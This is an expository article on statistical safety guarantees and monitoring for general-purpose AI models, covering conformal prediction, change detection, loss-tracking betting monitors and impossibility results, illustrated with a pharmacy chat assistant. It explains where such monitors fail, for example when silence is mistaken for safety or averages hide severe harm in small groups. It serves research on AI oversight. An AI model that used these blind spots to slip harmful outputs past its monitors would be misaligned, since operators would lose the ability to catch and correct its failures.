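# Shift detection and statistical safety guarantees for general-purpose AI models

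## What a calibrated guarantee says and what a change alarm adds

Many safety guarantees for machine-learning systems depend on a sample of past cases, called the calibration set. An engineer uses this set to compute a threshold and obtain a bound on how often the system will err on new cases. The bound holds only while the new cases resemble the old ones. Any difference between the two is called a shift, and a shift can void the bound. Engineers therefore use shift detection, which means statistically monitoring incoming data and raising an alarm when they no longer resemble the earlier sample.

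Calibrated guarantees and change alarms were both developed for systems with one definite task. General-purpose models, such as large language models, are offered for many tasks that nobody has listed in advance. Agents also take actions through tools and then encounter the results. The question is which probabilistic claims still hold for such systems.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chat assistant answers each customer question with a short list of replies from an approved library, and the chain wants the list to contain a correct reply at least 90% of the time. At the start of October, its staff draw 999 questions from September's traffic, look up the correct reply to each, and use the results to decide how long the lists must be. The resulting guarantee covers September's traffic, but in October customers may start asking about a product recall, or discover that the model behind the assistant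 also helps with homework. So the staff add a monitor to detect such changes, and decide to trust the guarantee until the monitor raises an alarm.

### How the threshold works

The natural method for the pharmacy is split conformal prediction, which puts a bound on the error rate of any predictive model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general recipe, which for the pharmacy comes to this:

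1. Take a model that has never trained on the 999 questions, and choose a score, a number that is high when a reply fits a question badly. One option is the model's own estimate of how unlikely the reply is.
2. Compute the score of the correct reply to each of the 999 questions.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the error rate the pharmacy will accept. With n = 999 and α = 10%, the position is 0.9 × 1,000, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score.
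4. For a new question, show every reply in the library whose score is at or below the threshold.

The list in the last step is a prediction set. Its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains a correct answer, is at least 90%. To see why, consider where the score of the new question's correct reply ranks among the 999 old scores. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 900 of them it is at or below the threshold.

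"No different in kind" means exactly that the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, so their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. The theorem requires only exchangeability, so it holds even if the model is poor and the sample is small. A poor model makes the lists longer, and in the worst case they include the whole library. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a badly chosen score can make the lists useless even though the 90% guarantee still holds.

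Most chat products write free text instead of choosing from a library. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a version that suits them. The operator runs the model on a sample of past prompts and records a loss for each response, which measures how bad it is, for instance the negative of an automatic safety score. Sorting these losses gives a threshold, and the assistant replaces any response whose loss exceeds it with an apology. At a 10% setting, at most 10% of new prompts then end in a refusal. This limits refusals but not the harm from the remaining responses, because the sample determines the threshold. Dobriban notes that the operator does not fully know the distribution of prompts, which depends on how future users behave, and has to treat a sample of past interactions as representative. He describes this family of methods as mainly in the research phase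 and usually not yet in mainstream products.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and over questions. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring deployed systems, points out the averaging over calibration sets. This matters little with 999 independent cases, because the true coverage of any one threshold then varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The averaging over questions matters more. Suppose 5% of the pharmacy's customers ask about drug interactions and the lists miss the correct reply every time. Overall coverage is still 90% if the lists succeed on 94.7% of everything else. Better calibration cannot fully remove this problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) credits Vovk, Lei and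 Wasserman with the proof that coverage for each individual input is impossible to guarantee when the distribution can be any continuous one.

Because coverage is an average over all questions, a shift in traffic can also lower it even if the model doesn't change. If questions about drug interactions rise from 5% to 20% of traffic, and the assistant performs as before on each kind of question, coverage drops from 90% to about 76%.

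### From Page's procedure to betting monitors

The field of detecting changes in data streams took shape in industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s under the influence of Walter Shewhart's control charts, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. A Shewhart chart plots each measurement and signals the first time one falls outside preset limits. Because the chart uses only the latest measurement, it can be very slow to catch a small change, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection*. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed accumulating evidence from successive measurements instead.

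His procedure, CUSUM (for cumulative sum), needs two distributions, one for the data before the change and one for the data after it. For each new case x, let L(x) be the probability of x under the "after" distribution divided by its probability under the "before" distribution. The logarithm of L(x) is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. Page's statistic W adds up these logarithms and never goes below zero:

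W(new) = max(0, W(old) + log L(x))

While nothing has changed, W keeps dropping back to zero. After a change it rises, and the alarm sounds when it passes a set threshold. Without the floor at zero, W would fall far below zero during a long quiet period, and evidence of a change would first have to bring it back up.

Statisticians judge such a monitor by two numbers. The average run length is the expected number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of cases between a change and the alarm. Raising the height lengthens both. In 1971, Lorden posed the problem of finding the monitor with the smallest worst-case expected delay among all those with at least a given average run length, where the worst case is taken over every moment of change and every history before it. He proved that Page's rule, which Page had designed by intuition, solves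 this problem in the limit of very rare false alarms. George Moustakides later proved it without the limit.

Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the delays of a procedure by Albert Shiryaev, which requires the distributions before and after the change and a probability for each possible moment of change. In one stream, the mean of a bell-curve measurement moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the alarm came about 500 cases later. When the mean moved by one full standard deviation, the average delay was about 9 cases with a 6% probability of a false alarm and about 28 cases with a probability of six in a million. Making false alarms ten thousand times less likely roughly tripled the delay.

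None of this carries over directly to a chat service, because nobody can write down the probability of a prompt under September's distribution, let alone under a future one. Betting monitors don't need these probabilities. Prinster and colleagues describe the standard construction. Each new case receives a p-value, which is the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values fall evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor starts with wealth 1 and bets that they won't. One simple bet favors small p-values, which mark unusual cases, and multiplies her wealth by 1 + (0.5 − p) each time. A p-value of 0.1 therefore turns 1 into 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 turns it into 0.6. While nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and no strategy based on past cases has an expected profit. If her wealth grows large,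 something has probably changed. Fourteen cases in a row with a p-value of 0.1 would raise it from 1 to more than 100.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, quantifies that evidence. If the null hypothesis (here, exchangeability) is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. A monitor that sounds when wealth reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often the staff check it.

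The bound is strong, but a single bettor is slow to detect a change that comes late. While nothing changes, she typically loses money, even though a few lucky histories keep her average wealth at 1. With the simple bet above, her wealth is typically near 10⁻²⁰ after 1,000 uneventful cases. If every p-value then fell to 0.1, she would need about 150 cases to reach 100, instead of the 14 she would need from a wealth of 1. Bettors who hedge lose more slowly, but they still have the problem that Page's floor at zero was meant to solve.

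*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) applies Page's remedy to betting. A new bettor with wealth 1 enters at every case. The monitor follows either the total wealth of all the bettors, which generalises a classical procedure by Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, or the wealth of the richest one, which generalises Page's. Either process is called an e-detector. If the alarm sounds when the monitored wealth reaches 1/a, the average run length, meaning the expected number of cases before a false alarm, is at least 1/a. To prove this, note that while nothing has changed, each bettor's expected wealth is at most 1, so the expected total when the monitor stops is at most the expected number of cases up to then. The total at an alarm is at least 1/a, so the expected number of cases before a false alarm is also at least 1/a.

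This guarantee is weaker than Ville's. A monitor built this way may well sound a false alarm eventually, and the rule limits only how often that happens. An operator can restore the stronger guarantee by giving the bettors starting stakes that add up to no more than 1. Shin and colleagues show that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the worst-case delay has no limit.

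In their demonstration, they monitored the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons' worth. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. They needed no probability model of the scores beyond a bound of 80 points on any margin, but they had to define the change beforehand, as a shift from an average margin of −1 or worse to one better than +1.

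Even that much is hard to specify for prompts and model outputs. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the bettor revise her guess as she goes. At each step she proposes a function that she expects to be higher on changed data, and her return depends on the gap between its value on the new case and its average before the change. That average is unknown and has to be estimated from a calibration set, so the run-length rule becomes an approximation that improves as the set grows. The proof also assumes that the set consists of independent draws from the distribution before the change. Like the guarantee, this kind of monitor therefore depends on a sample of normal conditions, and if the sample represents normal use poorly, both go wrong.

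### False alarms at a million interactions a day

The average run length counts cases, so how often false alarms occur depends on traffic. If a service handles a million interactions a day and staff reset the monitor after each false alarm, a bound of 10,000 on the run length allows about 100 false alarms a day. Limiting them to one a year requires a run length of about 365 million.

Under the e-detector rule, this means moving the alarm from a wealth of 10,000 to a wealth of 365 million. The added delay is smaller than these thresholds suggest because wealth compounds. In the simple game above, if every p-value drops to 0.1 at the change, a bettor who enters at that moment passes 10,000 after 28 cases and 365 million after 59. A subtler shift makes both delays much longer, but the second stays a little over twice the first because delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the threshold.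 Heavy traffic alone therefore does not prevent change detection. An operator who finds 100 alarms a day too many can raise the threshold and lose fairly little speed, provided the bettors' wealth grows under the shift.

### The argument that joins the two

The pharmacy's reasoning, which combines the certificate with the monitor, can now stand as an argument. Call it calibrate-then-monitor.

1. A reference distribution exists: September's questions are a fair sample of some stable pattern of use.
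2. Questions in deployment follow that distribution until some moment, and depart from it only then.
3. The monitor sounds soon after that moment.
4. The harm done between that moment and the alarm is tolerable.

Therefore the pharmacy may rely on the 90% for as long as the monitor is silent.

This list does not include the bound on false alarms. That bound limits the staff time and needless shutdowns that false alarms cause, and it is also the part of the scheme with the fewest assumptions about the change. Shin and colleagues' results on run length hold whatever form the change takes, even if an adversary picks the moment and the new distribution after watching the data. The argument depends on the delay, and bounding the delay requires stronger assumptions. Shin and colleagues prove delay bounds only in special cases, and they typically assume that the data after the change are independent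 of the data before it.

A monitor's silence doesn't show that nothing has changed, even if the monitor almost never gives a false alarm. The false-alarm bound limits the chance of an alarm given no change, but the pharmacy wants to know the chance of a change given no alarm, which the bound does not limit. A monitor that can never sound an alarm has an infinite average run length and satisfies every false-alarm bound. Shin and colleagues construct one in passing, in which the bettors never bet, so each keeps a wealth of 1 and the richest never crosses any threshold above 1.

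The probability that a shift has occurred when the monitor stays silent depends on the false-alarm rate and on two numbers the theorems don't give, the prior probability of a shift and the probability that the monitor would catch it. Suppose the staff think a shift in October is as likely as not, and the monitor has a 1% chance of sounding during the month if nothing changes. If it would catch the shift 99% of the time, a silent October lowers the probability of a shift from 50% to 1%. With the same false-alarm rate but only a 10% chance of catching the shift, silence lowers the probability to about 48%.

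Veeravalli and Banerjee explain why the field uses run lengths. Without probabilities for the moment of change, they write, the probability of a false alarm is "not well defined". Shiryaev's procedure tracks the probability that a change has already happened, which is what the pharmacy would like to know. But it requires knowing how likely a change is at each moment and what the data look like before and after. Nobody has that information for a product recall or a new trend in prompts.

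Whether the harm before the alarm is tolerable depends on the delay and on how much worse each case gets. In the earlier example, a surge in questions about drug interactions took coverage from 90% to about 76%. If the alarm comes after 5,000 cases, about seven minutes of traffic at a million interactions a day, the lists miss roughly 700 more correct replies than the certificate allowed for. If it takes a week, they miss about a million more. The pharmacy could perhaps tolerate either for questions about opening hours. For drug interactions, a single extra miss might be too many, in which case no achievable delay would be short enough.

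A change alarm can sound for a harmless shift and miss a harmful one. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, exchangeability fails and a standard monitor may sound, although young patients are well represented in the training data and easier to predict. If instead a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children, the patients' records can look the same while the link between records and risk changes, and a monitor that reads only the records misses the change. The pharmacy would face the same problem if the official advice on a drug changed, because the same questions would then have different correct replies. Monitors that track loss instead of change are meant to close this gap between shift and harm, but they need some label, meaning after-the-fact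 information on whether an output was right or harmful.

Every one of these assumptions is doubtful for general-purpose models and agents. A service open to any request has no obvious normal period to sample, and its use may drift continually instead of changing at one moment. Zhou and colleagues note that the directions of future shifts are by definition unknown, which makes it hard to guarantee a prompt alarm. An agent's own actions also change the data it sees next, and if it can move money or delete files, even a few harmful actions before the alarm may be too many.

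## Theorems on tracking harm directly instead of testing for change

The pharmacy's staff do not mind new kinds of customers as long as the assistant's replies stay correct, so they could monitor the loss instead of testing whether the data have changed. Such a monitor needs labels, but its false-alarm guarantee still holds under many of the shifts that invalidate a calibrated threshold.

### Testing whether the average loss is too high

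Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the null hypothesis that the average loss in deployment is at most the average loss on the reference distribution plus a tolerance chosen by the operator. A harmless shift leaves this hypothesis true, so any alarm it triggered would be a false one.

The operator computes U, an upper confidence bound on the reference loss, from labelled calibration cases. She then computes L, a lower confidence bound on the deployment loss, from labelled deployment cases. L is valid at all times simultaneously, so she can check it as often as she likes. The alarm sounds when L exceeds U plus the tolerance. If U and L each have at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever sounding a false alarm is at most 1%.

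The loss must be bounded, for example between 0 and 1, because otherwise the unseen data could contain a few enormous losses. The calibration cases must be independent draws from one distribution. The deployment cases must be independent of each other, but their distribution may drift. Labels can arrive late, and only some cases need them.

In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, fed it corrupted versions, and set the monitor to detect a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only one corruption, which moved the digit within the frame, did consistent harm, though it arguably looks the mildest to a person. A monitor that tests for any change could justifiably have raised an alarm for all of them.

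When the distribution drifts, their null hypothesis concerns the running risk, the average expected loss over all cases so far. A long period of low risk can therefore hide a later rise. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes its own replies, the staff tolerate an error rate of 5%, and the true rate is 2% for the first 1,000 labelled cases and 10% afterwards. The running risk passes 5% only after 600 more cases. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so an alarm would count as false.

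Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a stricter null hypothesis: at every step, the expected loss of the next case, given everything so far, is at most the tolerance ε. In the example this becomes false with the first case after the change. The evidence is again the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1. After each case with loss z, it changes by the rule

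W(new) = W(old) × (1 + λ(z − ε))

where λ is her stake, a number between 0 and 1/ε that she fixes before seeing the case. While the null hypothesis holds, no stake has an expected profit, so by Ville's inequality her wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The argument needs a bounded loss and a label for each case. It needs no assumption about how the distribution moves, and the cases may depend on each other.

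### How many labels an alarm takes

Suppose again that ε is 5%, that the true error rate is 10% from the start, and that the alarm sounds at a wealth of 100, which gives a false-alarm probability of 1%. Let the bettor stake λ = 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A wrong reply then doubles her wealth, and a correct one costs her 5.3% of it. At an error rate of 5% the two balance exactly, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. At 10%, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

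0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207

per case. Reaching 100 requires a total growth of ln 100 = 4.61, which takes about 223 labelled cases.

The growth rate of 0.0207 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a 10% and a 5% error rate, a measure of how quickly data from one distribution give evidence against another. The approximation is ln(1/δ) divided by this divergence, where δ is the false-alarm probability. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that for independent cases from a single distribution, no test with the same false-alarm probability that is certain to raise an alarm eventually can have a shorter average delay than this. The bettor above comes close to this bound. Her last win can carry her past 100 but never past 200, so her average delay is between 223 and 257 cases. She does so well because her stake happens to be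 the best for an error rate of 10%. A real operator doesn't know the rate in advance and will usually wait longer.

The delay depends heavily on how far the error rate exceeds the tolerance. With the same tolerance and false-alarm probability, the bound is about 33 cases for an error rate of 20% and about 4,640 for one of 6%. Detecting a small rise in harm therefore takes many cases, and detecting very rare harms takes even more. Making false alarms a hundred times less likely only doubles these bounds. The same pattern holds for detecting changes in loss in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), where the expected delay is shorter the more the shift raises the expected loss.

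All these figures assume that the harm starts with the first case. A bettor who has lost money through a long good period reacts late. If the error rate is 2% for 1,000 labelled cases and then rises to 10%, she needs about 2,100 cases instead of 223. The delay bound given by Timans and colleagues also grows the later the change comes. In their experiments the bettor stakes nothing while the average past loss is below the tolerance. This protects her wealth, but in the example she would place no bets on the first 600 cases after the change. They therefore also compute the average over a window of recent cases, and warn that this makes the monitor more prone to false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case. Like the e-detectors described earlier, this replaces the bound on the probability of ever sounding a false alarm with a bound on the average run length.

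If a monitor of this kind raises no alarm, that doesn't certify that the loss is low. To get a certificate, an operator can reverse the bet and multiply wealth by 1 + λ(ε − z), so that it grows when losses are low. If the true error rate is 2%, about 380 labelled cases bring the wealth to 100, and she can declare with 99% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Timans and colleagues note that this conclusion applies to future cases only if the distribution stays the same. Under arbitrary shift, the theorem limits false alarms but doesn't assure safety.

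A separate bettor also runs for each of many candidate thresholds, such as different cut-offs for flagging an input, and a threshold is discarded when its bettor reaches the alarm level. The false-alarm bound holds over time for each threshold separately, but it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold has survived so far.

### Monitoring with few labels

Labels are expensive because a person usually has to produce them. A common substitute is a second model that judges the outputs, but this model also makes errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many machine labels with a few true ones.

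Suppose the judge marks 4% of a large batch of unchecked replies as wrong. The staff also check a small random sample and find 9% wrong, while the judge marks 5% of the same sample as wrong. The judge understates the error rate by 4 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 4% + 4 points = 8%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the checked sample measures the judge's bias. It also varies less than an estimate from the staff's sample alone, provided the judge tends to agree with the staff. A weight controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Zhang and colleagues set this weight from past rounds, so a judge whose marks are unrelated to the truth gets a weight near zero.

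The null hypothesis, the alarm rule and the bound on false alarms are the same as in Podkopaev and Ramdas, but the corrected estimates replace those computed from labelled data alone.

Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee assumption-free, and it does hold for any judge and any pattern of shifts between rounds. The judge's quality affects only the speed. But in each round, the checked and unchecked replies must be independent draws from the same distribution, at least one reply must have a true label, and the weight must depend only on earlier rounds. If the pharmacy's staff check the replies that customers complained about, the checked replies are no longer a fair sample and the correction is wrong.

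The gain in speed was modest in their tests. Each round used one true label and 15 machine labels, with the allowed chance of a false alarm set at 25%. On images with gradually increasing noise, the true loss passed the limit at round 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about round 760, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about round 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. With a small language model answering questions, the combined monitor raised an alarm at about round 500, compared with round 530 for the monitor that used only true labels.

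### Allowing for an expected shift in the inputs

Tracking a loss ignores most of the information in each case. A score, such as the model's estimate of how unlikely the correct reply was, shows both whether a case failed and how close it came to failing. The conformal betting monitors described earlier use the whole score, but they also raise alarms for harmless shifts. *WATCH*, by Prinster and colleagues, keeps the score but changes the null hypothesis.

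The null hypothesis allows the mix of inputs to change at some point, as long as the change matches the monitor's estimate, but it requires the relation between an input and its correct output to stay the same. The test uses weighted p-values. Suppose drug-interaction questions rise from 5% to 20% of the pharmacy's traffic. Each drug-interaction question in the calibration set then counts four times as much, and every other question counts 0.84 times as much. If the estimate is accurate and the correct replies haven't changed, the weighted p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bettor can't expect to profit. The same weights also correct the prediction sets for the new mix. In practice, the weights come from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

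A second bettor watches only the inputs. When her wealth passes a set level, the main monitor starts to adjust its weights. The two together sort the alarms:

- If only the inputs monitor reacts, the shift is one the system can adapt to.
- If both react, the inputs have moved too far for the adjustment to work.
- If only the main monitor reacts, the relation between inputs and correct outputs has probably changed.

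The last diagnosis is only a suggestion, because it relies on the inputs monitor not having raised an alarm, and that monitor may have been too slow. The main monitor may also raise an alarm because the classifier estimated the weights badly. Prinster and colleagues list guarantees for approximate weights as future work.

In a test on US survey data about medical spending, the mix of people was changed after the 500th case. The shift was harmless because coverage rose, but the ordinary exchangeability monitor raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not. When the relation between inputs and outputs was changed instead, the weighted monitor raised an alarm after 116 cases on average, against 537 for a loss-tracking monitor from Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same 1% false-alarm limit. That comparison somewhat overstates the weighted monitor's advantage. When both methods only had to meet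 an average run length of 20,000, the weighted monitor took 102 cases and the loss tracker 111, and on data about bicycle rentals they took 156 and 154.

The paper's central theorem was wrong in its first four versions. It stated that the weighted p-values are independent of each other under the null hypothesis. The betting argument requires this independence, because if one p-value helps to predict the next, the bettor can profit even when the null hypothesis is true, and the false-alarm bound fails. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds the missing assumption, bag sufficiency, which says that, given the collection of past cases, the next case does not depend on their order. Prinster and colleagues write that they found the gap when they used Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, to review the theory. Their practical claims stand, because the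 null hypothesis in their experiments automatically satisfies the new assumption. The assumption would matter to anyone who extended the method to a conversation, where each question usually depends on the latest answer.

### A guarantee for any sequence of cases

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the hypothesis test and adjust the prediction sets instead. Their method needs no assumption about the data at all. It keeps a working error rate a, uses it to set the threshold for the next prediction set, and then updates it:

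a(new) = a(old) + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and miss is 1 if the last set lacked the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, each miss lowers a by 0.0045, which enlarges the sets, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

If a falls below 0, the next set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and a goes back up. If a rises above 1, the next set is empty, so it misses and a goes back down. So a always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T cases, the net change in a is γ times the allowed number of misses, αT, minus the actual number. Since a stays within a fixed range, this difference is bounded. If a starts at 10% and γ = 0.005, the misses never exceed a tenth of the cases by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21, for any sequence of data. The share of misses therefore converges to 10%.

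Gibbs and Candès predicted how much stock prices would fluctuate each day. They display four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because a fixed threshold clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive method kept its coverage over two-year windows about as close to 90% as chance would allow, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. It also did well on the other eight.

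However, the guarantee is an average over a long run, so useless sets can satisfy it. Suppose the pharmacy's scores became worthless, so that every list short of the whole library missed. After 23 misses in a row, a would fall below 0, and the assistant would show the whole library until a recovered and the misses resumed. In the long run it would show the whole library about nine times for every miss, so coverage would be 90%, as promised, but no customer would get any help. Like ordinary coverage, the guarantee also allows a miss on every drug-interaction question.

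Timans and colleagues describe rolling risk control, the extension of this method to other bounded losses, in terms of betting. They treat its running total of excess losses as wealth, which the method uses to enlarge its prediction sets instead of comparing it with an alarm level. The extension requires a parameter that always lowers the loss when raised. A chat assistant has such a parameter if it can refuse to answer and refusals count as harmless. Refusing everything is then the equivalent of showing the whole library.

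### What a general-purpose assistant would need

Someone first has to define the loss. The pharmacy can look up correct replies, but the operator of a general-purpose assistant has to score code, letters and medical advice on one bounded scale. If the scale only records whether an output is harmful, a wrong date and a deleted database count the same. If it is graded, the meaning of "5%" depends on the grades.

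As with coverage, the average can hide a severe failure in one area. Suppose medical questions are 1% of the traffic and the loss on them rises from 3% to 100%, but stays at 3% elsewhere. The overall average rises to just under 4%, so with a 5% tolerance the null hypothesis remains true and the monitor correctly raises no alarm. The operator could monitor medical questions separately, but she would have to think of the category in advance, and each category needs its own labels and adds its own chance of a false alarm.

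Given a loss, the methods differ in what else they demand:

| Method | What must hold for the traffic | What the operator must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on the loss (Timans and colleagues) | Nothing | A label for each monitored case before the next bet |
| Confidence bounds on the loss (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Monitored cases are independent of each other | Labelled calibration cases, then labels that may come late |
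| Prediction-powered monitoring (Zhang and colleagues) | Checked and unchecked cases in a round come from the same distribution | At least one true label per round and a judge model |
| Weighted conformal martingales (Prinster and colleagues) | Correct outputs for a given input stay the same | A label for each monitored case and an accurate estimate of the shift in inputs |
| Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès) | Nothing | A label after each case and a fallback that can't miss |

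Betting on the loss carries over most directly. If staff draw transcripts at random from each day's traffic and label them, the expected loss of each transcript is that day's average. The null hypothesis is then that the average loss is at most 5% every day, and testing it requires neither the September sample nor a stable pattern of use. Prediction-powered monitoring works with the same daily sampling and needs fewer labels. Weighted martingales fit poorly because the right answer to a given prompt can change with the news or the user's purpose, and because nobody has shown that a classifier can estimate the shift in free-text prompts accurately enough. Prinster and colleagues leave foundation models (their term for large general-purpose models) and agents to future work. Adaptive conformal inference suits stock prices, where the market supplies the label the next day, but a chat operator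 would have to label answers as fast as the assistant gives them.

The labeling rate also determines how soon the alarm is raised. If staff label 100 transcripts a day, the 223 cases in the earlier example take a little over two days. In that time, a service with a million interactions a day would produce about 110,000 more bad outputs than the tolerance allows. Doubling the traffic would double that excess without changing the delay.

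Finally, the theorems assume the labels are correct. A reviewer can check the opening hours the assistant gave, but often can't tell whether a long proof is valid or whether a piece of advice later hurt someone. If reviewers miss half of the bad outputs, a true rate of 10% looks like 5%, and a monitor with a 5% tolerance may never raise an alarm.

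## Proofs of what monitoring cannot establish for open-ended inputs

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so operators would like to judge a system from its unlabelled traffic alone. Several theorems show that this is impossible without further assumptions. Others show that even labelled data leave some questions open, such as how well the system serves small groups of users or how often it causes rare harms. All these proofs have conditions, and a service that doesn't meet them can still get a guarantee.

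### Identical prompts, different correct answers

Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's questions in October ask whether it is safe to combine two common drugs. The assistant answers yes every time, as it did in September. If the official advice hasn't changed, the assistant is right on 95% of all questions, including all of these. If the regulator reversed the advice on October 1, the assistant is right on only 85%.

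Customers who haven't heard the news ask the same questions in both worlds, and the model gives the same replies with the same confidence. A monitor that reads the prompts, the replies and even the model's internal state therefore reports the same accuracy in both, and that figure is wrong by at least 5 points in one of them. More traffic doesn't help, because the extra prompts would also be the same in both worlds.

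*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. An analyst who knows the full distribution of September's inputs and correct answers, and the exact distribution of October's inputs, can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in October only if her assumptions allow just one rule linking October's inputs to their correct answers.

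Two common assumptions each let an analyst compute a model's accuracy in October by reweighting labelled cases from September. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to a given input does not, and no input appears that couldn't have appeared before. Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but the mix of inputs for each answer does not. The two assumptions can give different results, and the analyst can't tell from the inputs which one holds.

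To see this, suppose the assistant has to decide whether a customer should see a doctor. In September 10% of customers needed one. Of those, 80% mentioned a rash, and so did 10% of everyone else. The assistant refers everyone who mentions a rash, which is the wrong decision in 11% of cases. In October the share of messages mentioning a rash rises from 17% to 31%:

- If more customers are ill and they describe their symptoms as before (label shift), the error rate is 13%. The assistant fails to refer 6% of all customers who should have seen a doctor.
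- If a message that mentions a rash is exactly as likely as before to come from someone who needs a doctor (covariate shift), the error rate is 18%. The missed referrals are only 1.7% of all customers.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that needs no new labels. If a model was right on 95% of past cases, the method finds the confidence level that the model exceeded on 95% of them, then estimates accuracy on new cases as the share above that level. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The shifts in these tests, which included blurred or otherwise corrupted images, mostly left the correct answers unchanged. The method would report the same accuracy in both of the pharmacy's worlds. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such performance estimators commonly assume that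 the link between inputs and correct answers is unchanged.

Other responses use a few labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) assumes that the shift is gradual, links each batch of unlabelled data to the next, and allows a limited number of new labels. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) covers a case where random errors corrupt the correct answers but the inputs stay the same, so monitoring the inputs would reveal nothing. A small labelled sample from the new period is enough to estimate the single error rate that matters. For the pharmacy, the delay approximation from the previous section gives about 66 labelled questions to distinguish a 15% error rate from a 5% one.

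The same argument limits prediction sets. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule has no new labels and must cover every class of answer in both worlds, it has to return larger sets than necessary in one of them. For the drug question, it would have to list both "yes" and "no", which is always valid but doesn't help the customer. The result concerns unrestricted shift. An assumption that links the old period to the new one reduces the number of possible worlds and can restore a guarantee without labels.

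Labels of failures also matter in a more abstract setting. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), training a detector only on correct statements is as hard as language identification, the classic problem of identifying which of many candidate languages produced a set of examples. The paper calls this a largely negative result. If the detector also sees wrong statements marked as wrong, detection is always possible eventually, though nobody can say in advance how many examples it will take.

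A chat service gets some labels from customers who complain, but only after they have read the reply. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes monitoring before an operator serves a prediction from monitoring afterwards, when labels are often available. An operator who wants to stop a bad reply before the customer sees it has no label for that reply, so she must always assume something about how past labels apply to it.

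### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A more modest goal for the pharmacy would be to detect individual prompts of a kind missing from September's sample and pass them to a pharmacist. Detecting such prompts is called out-of-distribution detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar examples alone.

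In this setting, the algorithm trains on familiar data and then has to sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the training sample grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If every pair is allowed, detection is not learnable. The main obstacle is overlap. When a prompt could come from either distribution, the right decision depends on which one produces it more often, and the algorithm has no training data from the unfamiliar one.

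Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which holds even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It applies when the detector comes from a family of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. They also find conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that there are finitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors is rich enough. Another is that only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and the family contains a detector that is close to the best both at accepting the familiar data and at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar data. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

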